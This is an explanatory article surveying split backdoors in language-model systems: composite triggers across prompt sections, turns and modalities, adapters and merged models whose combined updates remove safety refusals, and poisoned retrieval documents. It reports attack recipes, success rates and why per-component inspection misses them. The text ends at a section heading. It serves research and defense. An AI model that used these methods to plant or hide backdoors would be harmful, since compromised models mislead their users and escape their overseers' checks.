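# AI backdoors split across several components

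## What is a backdoor, and what does it mean to split one?

In machine learning, a backdoor is hidden behavior that a system shows only under a condition chosen by an attacker. Otherwise the system works normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. The condition is usually something in the input, such as a mark on an image or a phrase in a prompt, and is then called the trigger. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classes backdoors as poisoning attacks, which target a model's training stage, and traces the first backdoor to a 2017 paper on image classifiers.

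In that early work, the whole backdoor was in one model. Developers now get the parts of an AI system from many sources. These separately supplied parts, called components, include a general-purpose model, small add-ons that specialize it, and documents it consults. A split backdoor has parts in two or more components, and the attacker intends it to act only when those components are combined in one system.

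### A poisoned classifier

The attack in *BadNets* (2017) is still the easiest to follow. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg took a network that sorts photos of US traffic signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They copied some of the training images, pasted a picture the size of a sticky note onto the sign in each copy, and relabeled the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Then they trained the network on the original and altered images together. It learned to sort ordinary signs, but also to label a stop sign with the added picture as a speed-limit sign.

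Researchers measure such an attack by its attack success rate, the share of test inputs (here, stop signs with the sticker) that produce the attacker's intended behavior. Gu and colleagues tried three stickers and got rates of 90.3%, 93.7% and 94.2%. The three backdoored networks averaged between 87.1% and 90.2% accuracy on clean images, compared with 90.0% for a network without a backdoor. They also put a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and a backdoored network labeled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

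Gu and colleagues assumed a user who has an outside party train the network, keeps back some images, and accepts the network if its accuracy on those images reaches a target. The backdoored network passes this check because none of the images carries the sticker, and its accuracy on images without the sticker is nearly normal.

Gu and colleagues explained why the attack is possible by drawing two networks side by side. One classifies the image, the other detects the sticker, and a final layer changes the answer when the sticker is present. They rejected this design because the user fixes the architecture, so the attacker has to fit both jobs into one set of weights. In a system with many suppliers, an attacker may be able to contribute more than one part, which loosens that restriction.

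### The parts of an assembled system

Most systems start from a base model, a large network trained on general data. Its behavior depends on its weights, which are numbers arranged in matrices. W₀ denotes one such matrix.

To specialize the base model, a developer can continue training on examples of the task, which is called fine-tuning and ordinarily changes every weight. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a cheaper way. They freeze W₀ and learn only a correction to it:

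W = W₀ + ΔW, with ΔW = BA.

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank, r, is much smaller than d or k. In OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, a square matrix of width 12,288 holds about 151 million numbers, while B and A at rank 4 together hold about 98,000. The saved matrices B and A form a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter. For GPT-3 as a whole, Hu and colleagues cut the file that a developer must store for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Anyone can publish a file of that size, and users can switch adapters by subtracting one product BA and adding another.

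Model merging combines the weights of several fine-tuned models without further training. The usual recipe comes from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They subtract the base model's weights from those of a fine-tuned model and call the difference a task vector, τᵢ = Wᵢ − W₀. To merge several models, one adds their task vectors to the base:

W = W₀ + Σ λᵢτᵢ,

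where each λᵢ is a number that sets how strongly model i counts. It is a little surprising that this works. Yet when Ilharco and colleagues added pairs of task vectors from image classifiers, the merged model kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of two separate specialists. They also searched Hugging Face Hub, a public repository of models, found 427 compatible candidates, and tried adding each one's task vector to their own language models. The best additions raised the average score on four tasks from 78.1 to 78.6. The gain is small, but it came from weights that other people had trained and posted online.

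An adapter fits the same formula because its update, BA, is a low-rank task vector. Loading two adapters at full strength gives W₀ + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂. *When Does LoRA Reuse Work?* describes merging shared adapters, or routing inputs among them, as a common strategy when training data is unavailable.

Other components consist of text. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search step picks documents relevant to the user's question, and the system adds them to the prompt before the model answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis and Perez, 2020) describes this as combining two memories, the model's weights and an external store of text. *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) divides the process into retrieval, generation, and the knowledge integration that connects them. The external store is called the retrieval corpus, and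 anyone who can add a page to it can supply a component.

The prompt also combines standing instructions from the developer (the system prompt), documents from the retrieval step, and a question from the user. NIST attributes many weaknesses of language-model applications to instructions and data reaching the model through the same channel. A sentence in a retrieved document can therefore affect the model much as an instruction would.

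### Trigger, weights and content

An attacker can split the trigger into several keys. In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) divide a prompt into n sections and assign one key to each. The model should misbehave only when all n keys are present. Because an incomplete set can also activate the backdoor, they report both the attack success rate and the false triggered rate, which is the share of inputs with only some of the keys that still activate the backdoor.

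A backdoor can require several keys without being split. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) combines a particular opening token with a minimum input length, and only the two together should produce the malicious output. Both keys are in the same piece of text, so one filter that reads the text can check for both. In Huang and colleagues' attack, the keys are in different sections, so a filter that checks each section separately never receives the complete trigger.

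The weights can be split as well. Suppose that adding some update H to a model's weights would make it comply with harmful requests. In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build n modified models whose separate changes add up to nH. Merging by plain averaging divides the sum by n, so the merged model receives exactly H. The hard part is choosing changes that each do little harm on their own. The user's prompt needs no trigger, because the merge itself is the condition the attacker chose. *Colluding LoRA* (2026) describes the same kind of condition for adapters, where loading a particular set of them is enough to activate the backdoor.

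Weights can also be split into factors. In federated learning, where many participants train a shared model and submit updates, some systems have each participant submit an adapter's matrices A and B separately. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* that only the product of A and B changes the model, and that these systems never check the product.

Finally, an attacker can split content across documents. Suppose one document states that every company on a certain list has some property, and another states that a particular company is on the list. Neither document attributes the property to that company. If the attacker made up one of the premises, a model that retrieves both documents may well draw the false conclusion that the company has the property, even if the model's weights are entirely clean.

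Where an inspector would have to look depends on what is split. If the trigger is split, one model still contains the whole backdoor, and the inspector lacks only the input that sets it off. Split weights are harder to inspect because no single file contains the full harmful update. If the content is split, an inspector will find nothing wrong with the model, even after the most thorough examination.

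### One bad part, or several triggers

Some attacks on assembled systems resemble split backdoors but aren't split, because one component contains the whole backdoor before assembly. *BadMerging* (2024) shows that an attacker who contributes a single backdoored model can compromise the entire merged model, although the backdoor has to survive merging with weights and settings the attacker doesn't know. In *LoRATK*, an attacker trains one backdoor adapter and merges it with many useful adapters, which stay useful but gain the backdoor. In both cases, a good enough inspection of the attacker's original component could find the backdoor.

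A model can also contain several triggers that each work alone. *LoRAScan* (Obidov and Guo, 2026) distinguishes these multi-trigger attacks from composite ones, in which all the triggers must be present. Extra independent triggers give a tester more chances to hit one, but removing one leaves the others working. A composite backdoor is less likely to be discovered by accident the more triggers it requires.

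### A test for "only in combination"

Attackers may intend a backdoor to need all its parts and still fail to build one that does. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, a review of backdoors in federated learning, therefore define the property by measurement. Number the parts 1 to k. For any set S of parts, let ASR(S) be the attack success rate when only the parts in S are present. Choose a high threshold τ and a low threshold ε. The backdoor shows *necessary composition* if

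ASR(all k parts) ≥ τ, and ASR(S) ≤ ε for every proper subset S,

where a proper subset is any set with at least one part missing, including the empty set. (The plain τ is a success rate and has nothing to do with the task vectors τᵢ; the two literatures happen to use the same letter.)

Lian and colleagues call the pieces *independently effective* if at least one part reaches τ alone. If the full set reaches τ and neither description fits, they call this *partial composition*. They set τ = 0.8 and ε = 0.2 in their own classification, and none of their sixty split-trained image models met that standard.

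With two parts, there are only four rates to measure. The table applies the same thresholds to two invented pairs and one real pair, the modified Llama 3 models from Li and colleagues. Llama is Meta's family of openly released models. For the Llama pair, the rate is the share of harmful requests, from a standard set of 520, that drew a harmful answer.

| Parts present | Invented pair A | Invented pair B | Llama 3 pair |
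|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1% | 1% | 3.1% |
| Part 1 only | 4% | 85% | 23.3% |
| Part 2 only | 11% | 6% | 3.1% |
| Both | 92% | 93% | 81.0% |
| Result | Necessary composition | Independently effective | Partial composition |

Pair A passes, since 92% is above 80% and the highest incomplete rate, 11%, is below 20%. Pair B fails because part 1 produces nearly all of the effect by itself. The Llama 3 pair exceeds the 80% threshold by one point but fails because its first model alone gave harmful answers to 23.3% of the requests, above the 20% limit. Li and colleagues describe their modified models as comparable in safety to the originals, but this overstates the safety of the first model, whose rate was 1.0% before the modification. The merged figure also slightly overstates the attack's success, because where they do not specify the merging settings, they report the most harmful combination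 they tried.

Still, the jump from 23.3% to 81.0% is large, and the narrow failure shouldn't be given too much weight, since the same pair would pass at ε = 0.25. The paper's pair of Mistral models, from another open family, shows a different weakness of fixed thresholds. The two models scored 23.1% and 26.2% alone and 85.4% merged, so this pair fails as well. But the unmodified originals were already over the limit, at 25.0% and 21.9%. For such models, a comparison with the original rate would be more informative than a fixed ε.

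The definition is also somewhat ambiguous when applied to merging. Lian and colleagues wrote it for pieces of an image trigger, where a piece can simply be left out. For merged models, "part 1 only" could mean the first modified model by itself or the first modified model merged with a clean one. The table uses the first reading. A user who downloads only one of the two modified models is more likely to merge it with a clean model, and the rate could be different in that case.

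A backdoor split into k parts has 2ᵏ − 2 incomplete combinations, excluding the empty set. That is two for a pair, 14 for four parts and 1,022 for ten. To establish necessary composition, researchers have to measure all of them, or at least argue that the unmeasured ones are no worse.

### Who supplies the parts and who inspects them

Gu and colleagues considered two parties, a trainer who might be malicious and a user who checks the result. NIST describes a longer chain for generative AI, in which different organizations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build the application. Each organization can inspect what it receives, but an attacker who splits a backdoor exploits the gaps between these inspections.

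Adapters are a typical example of what an attacker and a defender each control. Obidov and Guo assume that the base model comes from an established organization and the adapter from a stranger on a public repository. The stranger controls how the adapter is trained but cannot alter the base model. The defender can read every number in the adapter and has some clean prompts to try, but does not know whether the adapter has a backdoor, or what its trigger and hidden behavior would be. This defender is fairly well equipped against a backdoor that lies wholly in the adapter. If the harmful update is divided between two adapters, the defender may examine each one but have no reason to examine them together.

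A platform that hosts models for merging can check each upload, but users merge the models later on their own machines, and the platform does not know which models they will pick or what λᵢ they will assign. With retrieval, the parts are combined even later, since NIST notes that these applications often build the model's context at run time, from outside sources and based on the query. An attacker who can edit one of those sources can do so after the corpus has been inspected, and nobody can inspect the prompt before the user asks a question.

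Per-component scanning inspects or tests each component without the others, while a joint test examines two or more components assembled as they would be used. If a backdoor has necessary composition and a tester runs any one part without the others, the hidden behavior appears at a rate of at most ε, however many prompts the tester tries. This limit applies only to behavior, so a scanner that reads weights might still find traces in a part that behaves well. NIST says that conventional scanning of model files helps with some supply-chain risks, but that detecting a poisoned model requires new methods.

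Splitting a backdoor has a drawback for the attacker, who needs the victim to bring all the parts together. Instead of choosing one poisoned model, the victim must choose both halves and use them in the same system. The attacker may be able to arrange this, for instance by advertising two adapters as complements or by writing documents that answer the same query.

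## How can a trigger be spread across the parts of a prompt?

Splitting a trigger into several parts makes ordinary users less likely to activate the backdoor by accident. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tested three backdoored models on 5,000 ordinary queries each. One-word triggers activated on 0.8% to 1.2% of queries, and two-word triggers on 0.2% to 0.3%. Two unrelated words that each appear in 1% of queries would appear together in only 0.01%, so this drop is smaller than expected by chance. Either the words tend to occur together, or the models sometimes acted on one word alone.

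*Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering* (2021) split the trigger between an image and the question about it, with one key in each. In October 2023, Huang and colleagues applied the idea to large language models in their Composite Backdoor Attack.

### One key in the instruction, one in the input

Huang and colleagues used prompts with two sections. The instruction describes a task, such as naming the emotion in a message, and the input contains the message. The attacker, who trains and publishes the model, chooses one common word for each section as its key.

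Training only on examples that contain both keys doesn't teach the model to require both. When Huang and colleagues tried it on LLaMA-7B, the input key alone activated the backdoor on up to 99.96% of test inputs, while the instruction key alone did almost nothing. The two keys always appeared together in training, so either one was enough to predict the attacker's answer. The attacker therefore also needs counterexamples that contain only some of the keys and keep the normal answer.

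With n keys, one for each section of the prompt, there are 2ⁿ − 2 kinds of counterexample, because each key can be present or absent and the combinations with all the keys or none of them don't count. With two keys, the counterexamples are the two cases where only one key is present. The same formula applies to any backdoor split into n parts.

For text, even this was too few. After training with both kinds, each key alone in its proper section activated the backdoor on fewer than 3% of inputs, but putting both keys in the instruction activated it on 44%, and putting both in the input section on 23%. The model had learned the keys but not their positions. If each key can be in any of the n sections or absent, it has n + 1 possibilities, so there are (n + 1)ⁿ − 2 wrong arrangements, again leaving out the empty one. This gives 7 for two keys, 62 for three and 623 for four. Huang and colleagues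 tested all seven arrangements for two keys and found that training against five of them was enough.

This growth limits how finely an attacker can divide a trigger. Any wrong arrangement that the model doesn't learn to ignore may activate the backdoor, and only testing can show whether it does. Huang and colleagues used only two sections in their experiments, and they acknowledge that preventing every false activation becomes hard with too many sections. For three sections, they suggest treating two as a block and applying the two-section method twice.

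The attack worked well with two sections. The tests covered five language models of about 6 to 7 billion parameters and three text datasets. The best-known result is for LLaMA-7B on Emotion, a dataset of short messages with six possible labels. With 3% poisoned examples, the attack success rate was 100% and the highest false triggered rate was 2.06%, which meets the standard for necessary composition (at least 80% and at most 20%). An unpoisoned model had "false triggered" rates of 2.2% to 3.0% on the same tests because it sometimes chose the attacker's label by mistake, so the incomplete keys had no visible effect. The success rate needs a similar correction, since the unpoisoned model gave the attacker's label to 16.5% of the fully keyed messages, presumably because it was the right answer for many of them.

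Other results were less stable. On LLaMA-30B, the attack succeeded 96.5% of the time with 3% of examples poisoned, 50.3% with 5%, and 100% with 10%. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model can overlearn the counterexamples and treat the keys as a sign to behave normally. They also tested two models that accept images, placing one key in the picture and one in the text. At the highest poisoning level, both keys together activated the backdoor on more than 92% of inputs, and either key alone did so on fewer than 10%. With less poisoning, the text key alone sometimes activated it on more than 60% of inputs, while the rate for the image key alone stayed near zero.

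### Why two keys in one section stand out

A defender might look for keys by checking whether a section of the prompt reads oddly. Huang and colleagues used two measures, perplexity and change in embedding, to estimate how visible their keys would be. Perplexity is higher when a language model predicts a text less well, so a stray word raises it. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and the change in embedding is one minus the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and altered sections.

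The table gives the increase in perplexity on the Emotion dataset.

| Where the two keys are | Instruction alone | Input alone | Whole prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in each section | 505 | 572 | 27.0 |
| Both in the instruction | 1,601 | 0 | 30.5 |
| Both in the input | 0 | 1,294 | 22.3 |

The instruction is a short sentence, and two stray words make it about three times as surprising as one does. The embedding also changes more with two keys in the instruction (0.030) than with one (0.013). A filter that scores each section separately and flags only large changes could therefore catch two keys in one section but miss them when they are in different sections.

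In the last column, where the filter scores the whole prompt, splitting the keys gives no clear advantage, and on this dataset two keys in the input section are less conspicuous than split keys. Huang and colleagues argue that splitting is still the safer choice because an attacker usually doesn't know which kind of filter the victim uses. That seems fair, but it means that the extra stealth depends on the defender inspecting the sections separately. Scoring the whole prompt is not a reliable defense either, since the increases in that column are all small. ONION, a defense that deletes words that raise perplexity, removed none of the instruction keys and 12.1% of the input keys when the attacker placed them naturally.

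### Length as a key

The length of a prompt can serve as the trigger instead of a word, as in *MetaBackdoor* (May 2026). Language models encode the position of each token (a word or piece of a word) to represent word order, and the length of the text can be recovered from these positions. In one experiment, the researchers took inputs too short to activate the backdoor and increased the spacing between the encoded positions without changing the text. The attacker's label then appeared on 81.7% of inputs at double spacing and 100% at triple spacing, up from a natural rate of 24.2%. Shifting all the positions by the same amount had no effect, so the model was evidently responding to the distances between tokens.

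When the researchers combined a length threshold with a word, the word at first dominated, much as one key had in the Composite Backdoor Attack, and the backdoor activated on short prompts that contained the word. The researchers largely corrected this by adding more counterexamples close to the threshold.

When a trigger depends on length, the victim can meet that condition just by continuing the conversation. One length-only backdoor, meant to leak the conversation, succeeded in 1% of conversations under 500 tokens and 75% of those with 700 or more. ONION, a defense that deletes out-of-place words, did little against length triggers because the text contained no odd word. Its most aggressive setting reduced success on a different length-only backdoor from 100% to 90.5%, and only because deleting words made some prompts too short.

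### Keys spread over a conversation

Chat systems put earlier messages back into the prompt, so an attacker can also place keys in different turns. *Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models* (2024) uses whole scenarios as keys, such as a certain kind of request, and the backdoor is meant to act only after all of them have occurred. In *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2024) modeled their backdoor on threshold secret sharing, a cryptographic method that divides a secret into n pieces so that any k of them recover it and k − 1 reveal nothing. They likewise wanted k − 1 keys to have no effect.

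Training a model to respond only when both keys are present doesn't guarantee that it will. In the best run on Mistral-7B, the attack succeeded 99.65% of the time with the two keys in two user messages, and no more than 1.4% of the time with either key alone. In one run on Llama-3-8B, it succeeded 89.0% of the time with both keys but also 59.8% of the time with the second key alone. That model also misbehaved in about 14% of conversations with no key, so it had learned the backdoor poorly in general.

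A trigger can depend on the position in the conversation. Lu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Turn-Based Structural Triggers*, consider an attacker who tampers with the code that computes a model's training error and leaves the stored data untouched. Their backdoor acts only from the ninth reply onward, and a variant also requires a particular word. They tested all four combinations of the two conditions on four models. When both conditions were met, the attack succeeded between 95.6% and 98.7% of the time, and the false activation rate was at most 0.02%. To separate the effect of turn number from that of length, they also varied the conversation length with the turn-only version. It worked at the ninth turn whether the conversation had about 1,800 tokens or 3,900, and stayed inactive at the eighth turn with 3,800. An auditor who stops after a few exchanges would therefore not activate the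 backdoor.

*Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (Imu, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that makes the model's behavior worse in stages as different keys appear. The model first leaves out a step of its reasoning, then reasons wrongly but still gives the correct answer, and finally gets the answer wrong too. A separate controller program counts the different keys that have appeared so far and passes the current stage to the model in a hidden token. The attacker therefore has to compromise the software around the model as well, and a review of that software could find the controller.

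### Image and text

Images and text seem ideal for a split trigger because they enter a model through separate channels. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on models that read both, reports that a dual-key attack succeeded about 98% of the time on two models for one attacker goal, and substantially less often for another goal. But a high success rate with both keys present doesn't show that both were needed.

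Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When One Modality Rules Them All*, tested this directly on a model that edits images according to written instructions. Let v(S) measure how much closer the output is to the attacker's picture than to the normal one when the keys in S are present. The interaction between the two keys is

I = v(both) − v(image) − v(text) + v(neither).

If the backdoor worked only when both keys were present, the interaction term I would equal the whole effect, and a fair division of the credit would give each key half. In one run where every poisoned example had both keys, the text key's credit was 0.953, the image key's was 0.005, and I was about −0.009, so the text key alone produced almost all of the effect. The pattern was similar in all 18 configurations, and the interaction was always negative. The training objective combined clean and poisoned examples but had no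 term for examples with only one key, so this is probably the same failure that Huang and colleagues found when they left out the counterexamples.

Counterexamples don't always stop a backdoor from activating on an incomplete set of keys, though. In *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026) attacked models that control a robot arm from camera images, readings of the arm's joints and a written instruction. With keys in the joint readings and the image, and counterexamples for each, the attack worked on 79% of test frames in a sorting task and never on incomplete keys. In a pick-and-place task, it worked on 43% of frames with the full set and 46% with an incomplete set. With a third key in the instruction, the attack worked on 71% of frames in the sorting task and 63% in the pick-and-place task, with no unintended activations. Another word in the instruction could switch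 the backdoor off. The percentages count recorded frames on which the model's first predicted movement was close to the attacker's target. On a physical arm, Syeda and Elmahallawy only acted out the intended behavior with scripted movements.

### The cost of searching for unknown keys

Suppose a tester knows that a model may have a backdoor with one key in the instruction and one in the input, but not what the keys are. Suppose also that each key is a single token from a vocabulary of 32,000, that the complete trigger always works, and that the tester would recognize the hidden behavior. If each key works alone, the tester can try every token in the instruction and then every token in the input, which takes at most

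32,000 + 32,000 = 64,000 trials.

If the keys work only together, the tester has to try every pair:

32,000 × 32,000 = 1,024,000,000 trials.

At 100 trials per second, the first search takes about 11 minutes and the second about 119 days. When the keys work only together, the search must cover every combination, so the numbers of candidates for each key multiply instead of adding up. Three such keys have about 33 trillion combinations, which would take over 10,000 years to search.

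The product is the most trials a naive search would need. A tester could put 100 candidate tokens in each section at once, so that one trial covers 10,000 pairs and about 102,000 trials cover them all. But a key might not work among 99 other tokens, and a model might behave strangely on such a prompt even without the keys. Real keys can also be phrases or topics, for which there is no complete list to try.

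A length threshold adds much less to the tester's search than a second word does, because the tester can make every prompt long and search for the word as before, in 32,000 trials. If the backdoor requires one exact length out of a thousand, the search takes 32 million trials. *MetaBackdoor* recommends comparing similar prompts of different lengths. A turn condition is as easy to satisfy as a length threshold, since the tester can test late in a conversation. But each trial then takes more work, and Lu and colleagues point out that a tester with a fixed budget can cover fewer cases.

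### Recovering a partial signal

The billion-trial figure assumes that one correct key on its own looks exactly like a wrong one. If a correct key has any measurable effect by itself, the tester can find the keys separately. For example, it might slightly raise the probability of the attacker's output without making that output appear. The tester could score all 32,000 tokens in each section, keep the best 100 from each, and try those 10,000 pairs. This would take 74,000 trials in total, not many more than if each key worked alone.

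There is some evidence that such signals exist. Lu and colleagues warn that a model may still give the attacker's response a high probability when the condition isn't met, and they added a training term to suppress that probability. When they removed the term from the turn-only version of one model, the share of other turns that stayed normal fell from 99.99% to 97.44%. An attacker who expects testers to look for the signal can therefore weaken it. To use the signal, a tester also needs access to the model's probabilities and some idea of which output to watch.

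Length conditions can be easier to notice, because models learn a gradual transition instead of a sharp threshold. One *MetaBackdoor* model was meant to leak its system prompt only at 64 tokens or more, but it did so 15% of the time at 60 tokens and 55% at 63. In a model with a length-only backdoor, a simple classifier could also perfectly separate long inputs from short ones using the final layer, while a clean model had lost some of the length information by that layer. A tester could look for this difference without knowing what the backdoor does, but would have to suspect that length was involved.

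Repeating one key can sometimes activate a backdoor meant to require two. When Tong and colleagues put the first key in two messages and left out the second, some Mistral models still misbehaved in about 75% of conversations. These models had apparently learned to count odd strings more than to recognize two particular ones. A tester who tried each candidate twice would have found such a key in a search of ordinary size. When the keys were people's names, repetition worked in fewer than 0.3% of conversations.

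The search is much easier once someone has a prompt that activates the backdoor. Removing any one key should stop it, so deleting each word in turn from a 200-word prompt takes about 200 trials. Obidov and Guo try to recognize such prompts as they arrive, from spikes in an adapter's activations. Tong and colleagues tested a defense called BKI, which scores each word by its influence on the model's last hidden layer, but it barely weakened the attack on Mistral. They explain that single tokens have little influence and only the combination matters. That is hard to reconcile with a backdoor that needs both keys, since deleting either one should change the answer completely. Perhaps the influence score is the problem, and checking whether deleting a word removes the malicious answer would work better.

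## How can adapters that are safe alone make a model unsafe together?

When an attacker splits only the trigger, one model usually still contains the whole backdoor. *Colluding LoRA*, published by Sihao Ding in March 2026, describes an attack that splits the harmful change to the weights between two LoRA adapters, which are small updates that specialize a base model. Each adapter does a useful job and, on its own, leaves the model's refusals in place, but a model with both adapters loaded complies with most harmful requests.

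In this scenario, the victim picks adapters from a public repository and adds them to a base model trained to refuse harmful requests. The attacker can upload adapters but can't change the base model, the repository's checks or the victim's software. Because the base model's weights are public, the attacker can prepare and test the adapters in private.

### Three conditions on three states

The attacker wants the model to behave differently depending on which adapters the user has loaded.

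| Adapters loaded | Harmful requests | Ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| First only | Refuse | Do the first adapter's task well |
| Second only | Refuse | Do the second adapter's task well |
| Both | Comply | Answer normally |

Let W₀ be the base model's weights, Δ₁ and Δ₂ the two adapters' updates, and H(W) the share of harmful requests that a model with weights W complies with. The middle column then becomes

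H(W₀ + Δ₁) ≈ H(W₀),

H(W₀ + Δ₂) ≈ H(W₀),

H(W₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂) ≈ 1.

The first two conditions hide the attack from anyone who tests one adapter at a time, and the third is the attack. Ding trains the two adapters together to meet all three, and reports that training often collapses without an explicit constraint on each adapter alone, because compliance is easier for the model to learn than the subtler safety conditions.

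Two adapters that are safe alone can make a model unsafe together because a model's behavior is not a linear function of its weights. For example, a model might refuse a request whenever some internal score is at least 50, and harmful requests might score 100. If each adapter lowers the score by 30, a harmful request scores 70 with either one loaded, so the model still refuses. With both loaded, it scores 40 and the model complies. No one has found a single such score that explains Ding's result, but the example shows how updates can add up exactly while the visible behavior changes all at once.

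The user's prompt doesn't need a trigger, such as a special word or suffix. Ding tested the models with plain harmful requests, so the only condition is that someone has loaded both adapters together.

### Results on three models

Ding tried the attack on versions of three open-weight models that follow instructions and refuse harmful requests: Llama3-8B, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, and Google's Gemma2-2B. (The number before the B is the size in billions of parameters.) The first adapter makes the model write in Shakespearean English, and the second improves its answers to school math problems. Each adapter has less than 0.5% as many parameters as the model it modifies.

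The harmful requests came from AdvBench, the set of 520 that Li and colleagues also used for their merged models. Ding trained on one part of it and tested on the rest. Ding then had the answers judged automatically by Llama Guard 3, which checks for violations of safety rules, and by the official classifier of HarmBench, a more difficult set of harmful requests.

On Qwen2.5-7B, neither adapter alone produced any harmful compliance on AdvBench. With both loaded, the harmful compliance rate was 100% as measured by Llama Guard 3 and 91.1% as measured by the HarmBench classifier. On Llama3-8B, the pair reached 98.2%. The Qwen pair meets the 80% and 20% thresholds for necessary composition on AdvBench with either classifier.

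The rates were lower on the HarmBench requests, but the pattern was the same. Ding thinks this is probably because the training requests came from AdvBench. Each adapter had also been trained to refuse AdvBench requests when used alone, so its 0% rate on other requests from that collection came from a fairly easy test of safety. HarmBench is the better guide to how the single adapters or the pair would respond to unfamiliar requests.

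In the sample conversations that Ding published, the base model words its refusals differently from one request to the next, while both adapters, when used alone, answer all four harmful examples with the same short apology. An inspector might notice this small difference, but an adapter honestly trained to be cautious could also repeat the same apology.

### What the pair does to ordinary answers

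A user might not suspect the adapters, because the model still did normal work well. Ding found little change in scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, or in perplexity on general text, whether the model had one adapter or both. On Llama3-8B, the style adapter cut perplexity on Shakespearean text from 15.91 to 5.64, and the math adapter cut perplexity on math problems from 3.49 to 2.03. Most of the gain remained when both were loaded. The models also refused only 0.4% to 3.0% of harmless requests in every configuration.

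In one sample conversation, the model is asked how to make a sandwich. With only the style adapter, it gives instructions in mock-Elizabethan English. With both adapters, it gives five plain steps with no trace of the style. This is only one example, but someone who loaded the style adapter for its style might be disappointed and remove it.

### Does any second adapter have this effect?

Merging can weaken a model's refusals by accident, so Ding also had to check whether any second adapter would have the same effect. Ding trained an ordinary programming adapter and merged it with each member of the pair separately. With the first member, the model complied with harmful requests about as often as with the programming adapter alone, and far less often than with the full pair. With the second, it kept refusing. Perplexity remained stable in these merges, so the models hadn't broken down.

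That is good evidence that the two adapters depend on each other, but the control used only one outside adapter. It also didn't cover loading the pair and the programming adapter together, which seems likely in practice.

When the harm is all in one adapter, an unrelated second adapter tends to dilute it. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026) examined four adapters trained on bad advice in a narrow field, such as finance, which also make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Mixing in a harmless adapter weakened this broad misbehavior more than the narrow bad advice, so someone who tested the mixture only with general questions could miss the bad advice that remained. In Ding's attack, by contrast, the second adapter supplies the missing half of the harm, and testing with general harmful requests readily reveals it.

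### A map between the base model and the pair

Users don't always load adapters at full strength. To see what happens in between, Ding gave each adapter its own scaling factor:

W(s₁, s₂) = W₀ + s₁Δ₁ + s₂Δ₂.

The base model is at the point (0, 0), the single adapters are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the pair is at (1, 1). Ding measured two losses on harmful requests at points across this plane. The compliance loss is low when the model assigns a high probability to a harmful answer, and the refusal loss is low when it assigns a high probability to a refusal.

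The base model has a high compliance loss and a low refusal loss, as expected of a safe model. Moving from the base model toward either adapter gradually lowers the compliance loss and hardly changes the refusal loss. Near the combination of both adapters, the compliance loss drops steeply and the refusal loss rises to a peak. This resembles the example with the score of 100. Each adapter alone makes harmful answers more probable, but refusals remain more probable still.

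Each adapter therefore has some effect on its own. A tester who reads only the model's answers sees refusals, but measuring the probability of a harmful answer might show that it has risen. Whether this would help in practice depends on how much ordinary adapters shift the same probability, since a defender would need to tell malicious adapters from ordinary ones.

The low-loss region extends some distance around (1, 1). Ding infers that the attack should survive small changes in the scaling factors and some weighted merges. This is plausible, but the map shows losses, which don't translate directly into a share of harmful answers.

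Adapters are commonly merged by averaging, which makes the factors add up to 1. An equal average puts the model at (0.5, 0.5), halfway between the base model and the pair, and a 70/30 average puts it at (0.7, 0.3). These points all lie on the line between the two single adapters, and none is close to (1, 1). A pair that Ding designed to be added at full strength could well fail when a user averages it.

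Li and colleagues tested unequal merge weights in a related attack, using modified models designed to be averaged. Their merged Mistral model gave harmful answers to 84.8% of requests when the split was 60 to 40, but to 46.9% at 90 to 10. They also varied the strength of the whole merged update. For Llama 3, the rate was 81.4% at full strength and 20.0% when the update had at most 40% of its strength, with the steepest change, by their account, near 60%. Averaging Ding's adapters would leave the pair at 50% of its intended strength. The two attacks differ too much for these numbers to apply to Ding's adapters, but a user's choice of merge weights evidently can decide whether a split backdoor works.

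### Two, three or four adapters

An attacker can divide the harmful change among more adapters, so that each one contributes less. Ding tested this on Llama3-8B. With a single harmful adapter, the model complied with many harmful requests, which any direct test would reveal. When the change was split between two adapters, the average compliance rate with only one loaded fell to about the base model's level, while the rate with both loaded stayed high. A third adapter lowered the individual average further. A fourth made the attack hardly any stealthier, and the compliance rate with the full set leveled off.

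Somewhat oddly, a third adapter could improve on the base model's level. Perhaps practice in refusing makes each adapter slightly more cautious than the model it modifies.

These averages don't show that the larger sets need every adapter to work, because they leave out incomplete sets of two or more adapters. If two adapters out of three were enough to suppress refusals, the individual average wouldn't show it, and someone who tested pairs would find the attack sooner than the attacker intended.

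More adapters also make it less likely that anyone assembles the full set. Suppose 100,000 people load the first adapter, and one in ten of the people who load each adapter also loads the next. Then 10,000 people complete a set of two, 1,000 complete a set of three, and 100 complete a set of four. Ding concludes that two or three adapters suit the attacker best. If the attacker improves the odds by recommending that people use the adapters together, defenders can also learn from the recommendation which ones to test together.

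The files must also work once the user has loaded them, and files from public repositories don't always work. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) describes checking, before a merge, whether adapters match the base model their publishers declare and how large their updates are. For one merging method, this raised the merged model's score on a math test by 11.1 percentage points. Some of the adapters were apparently unfit to merge, and an attacker's pair could fail for equally ordinary reasons.

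### Is this still a backdoor?

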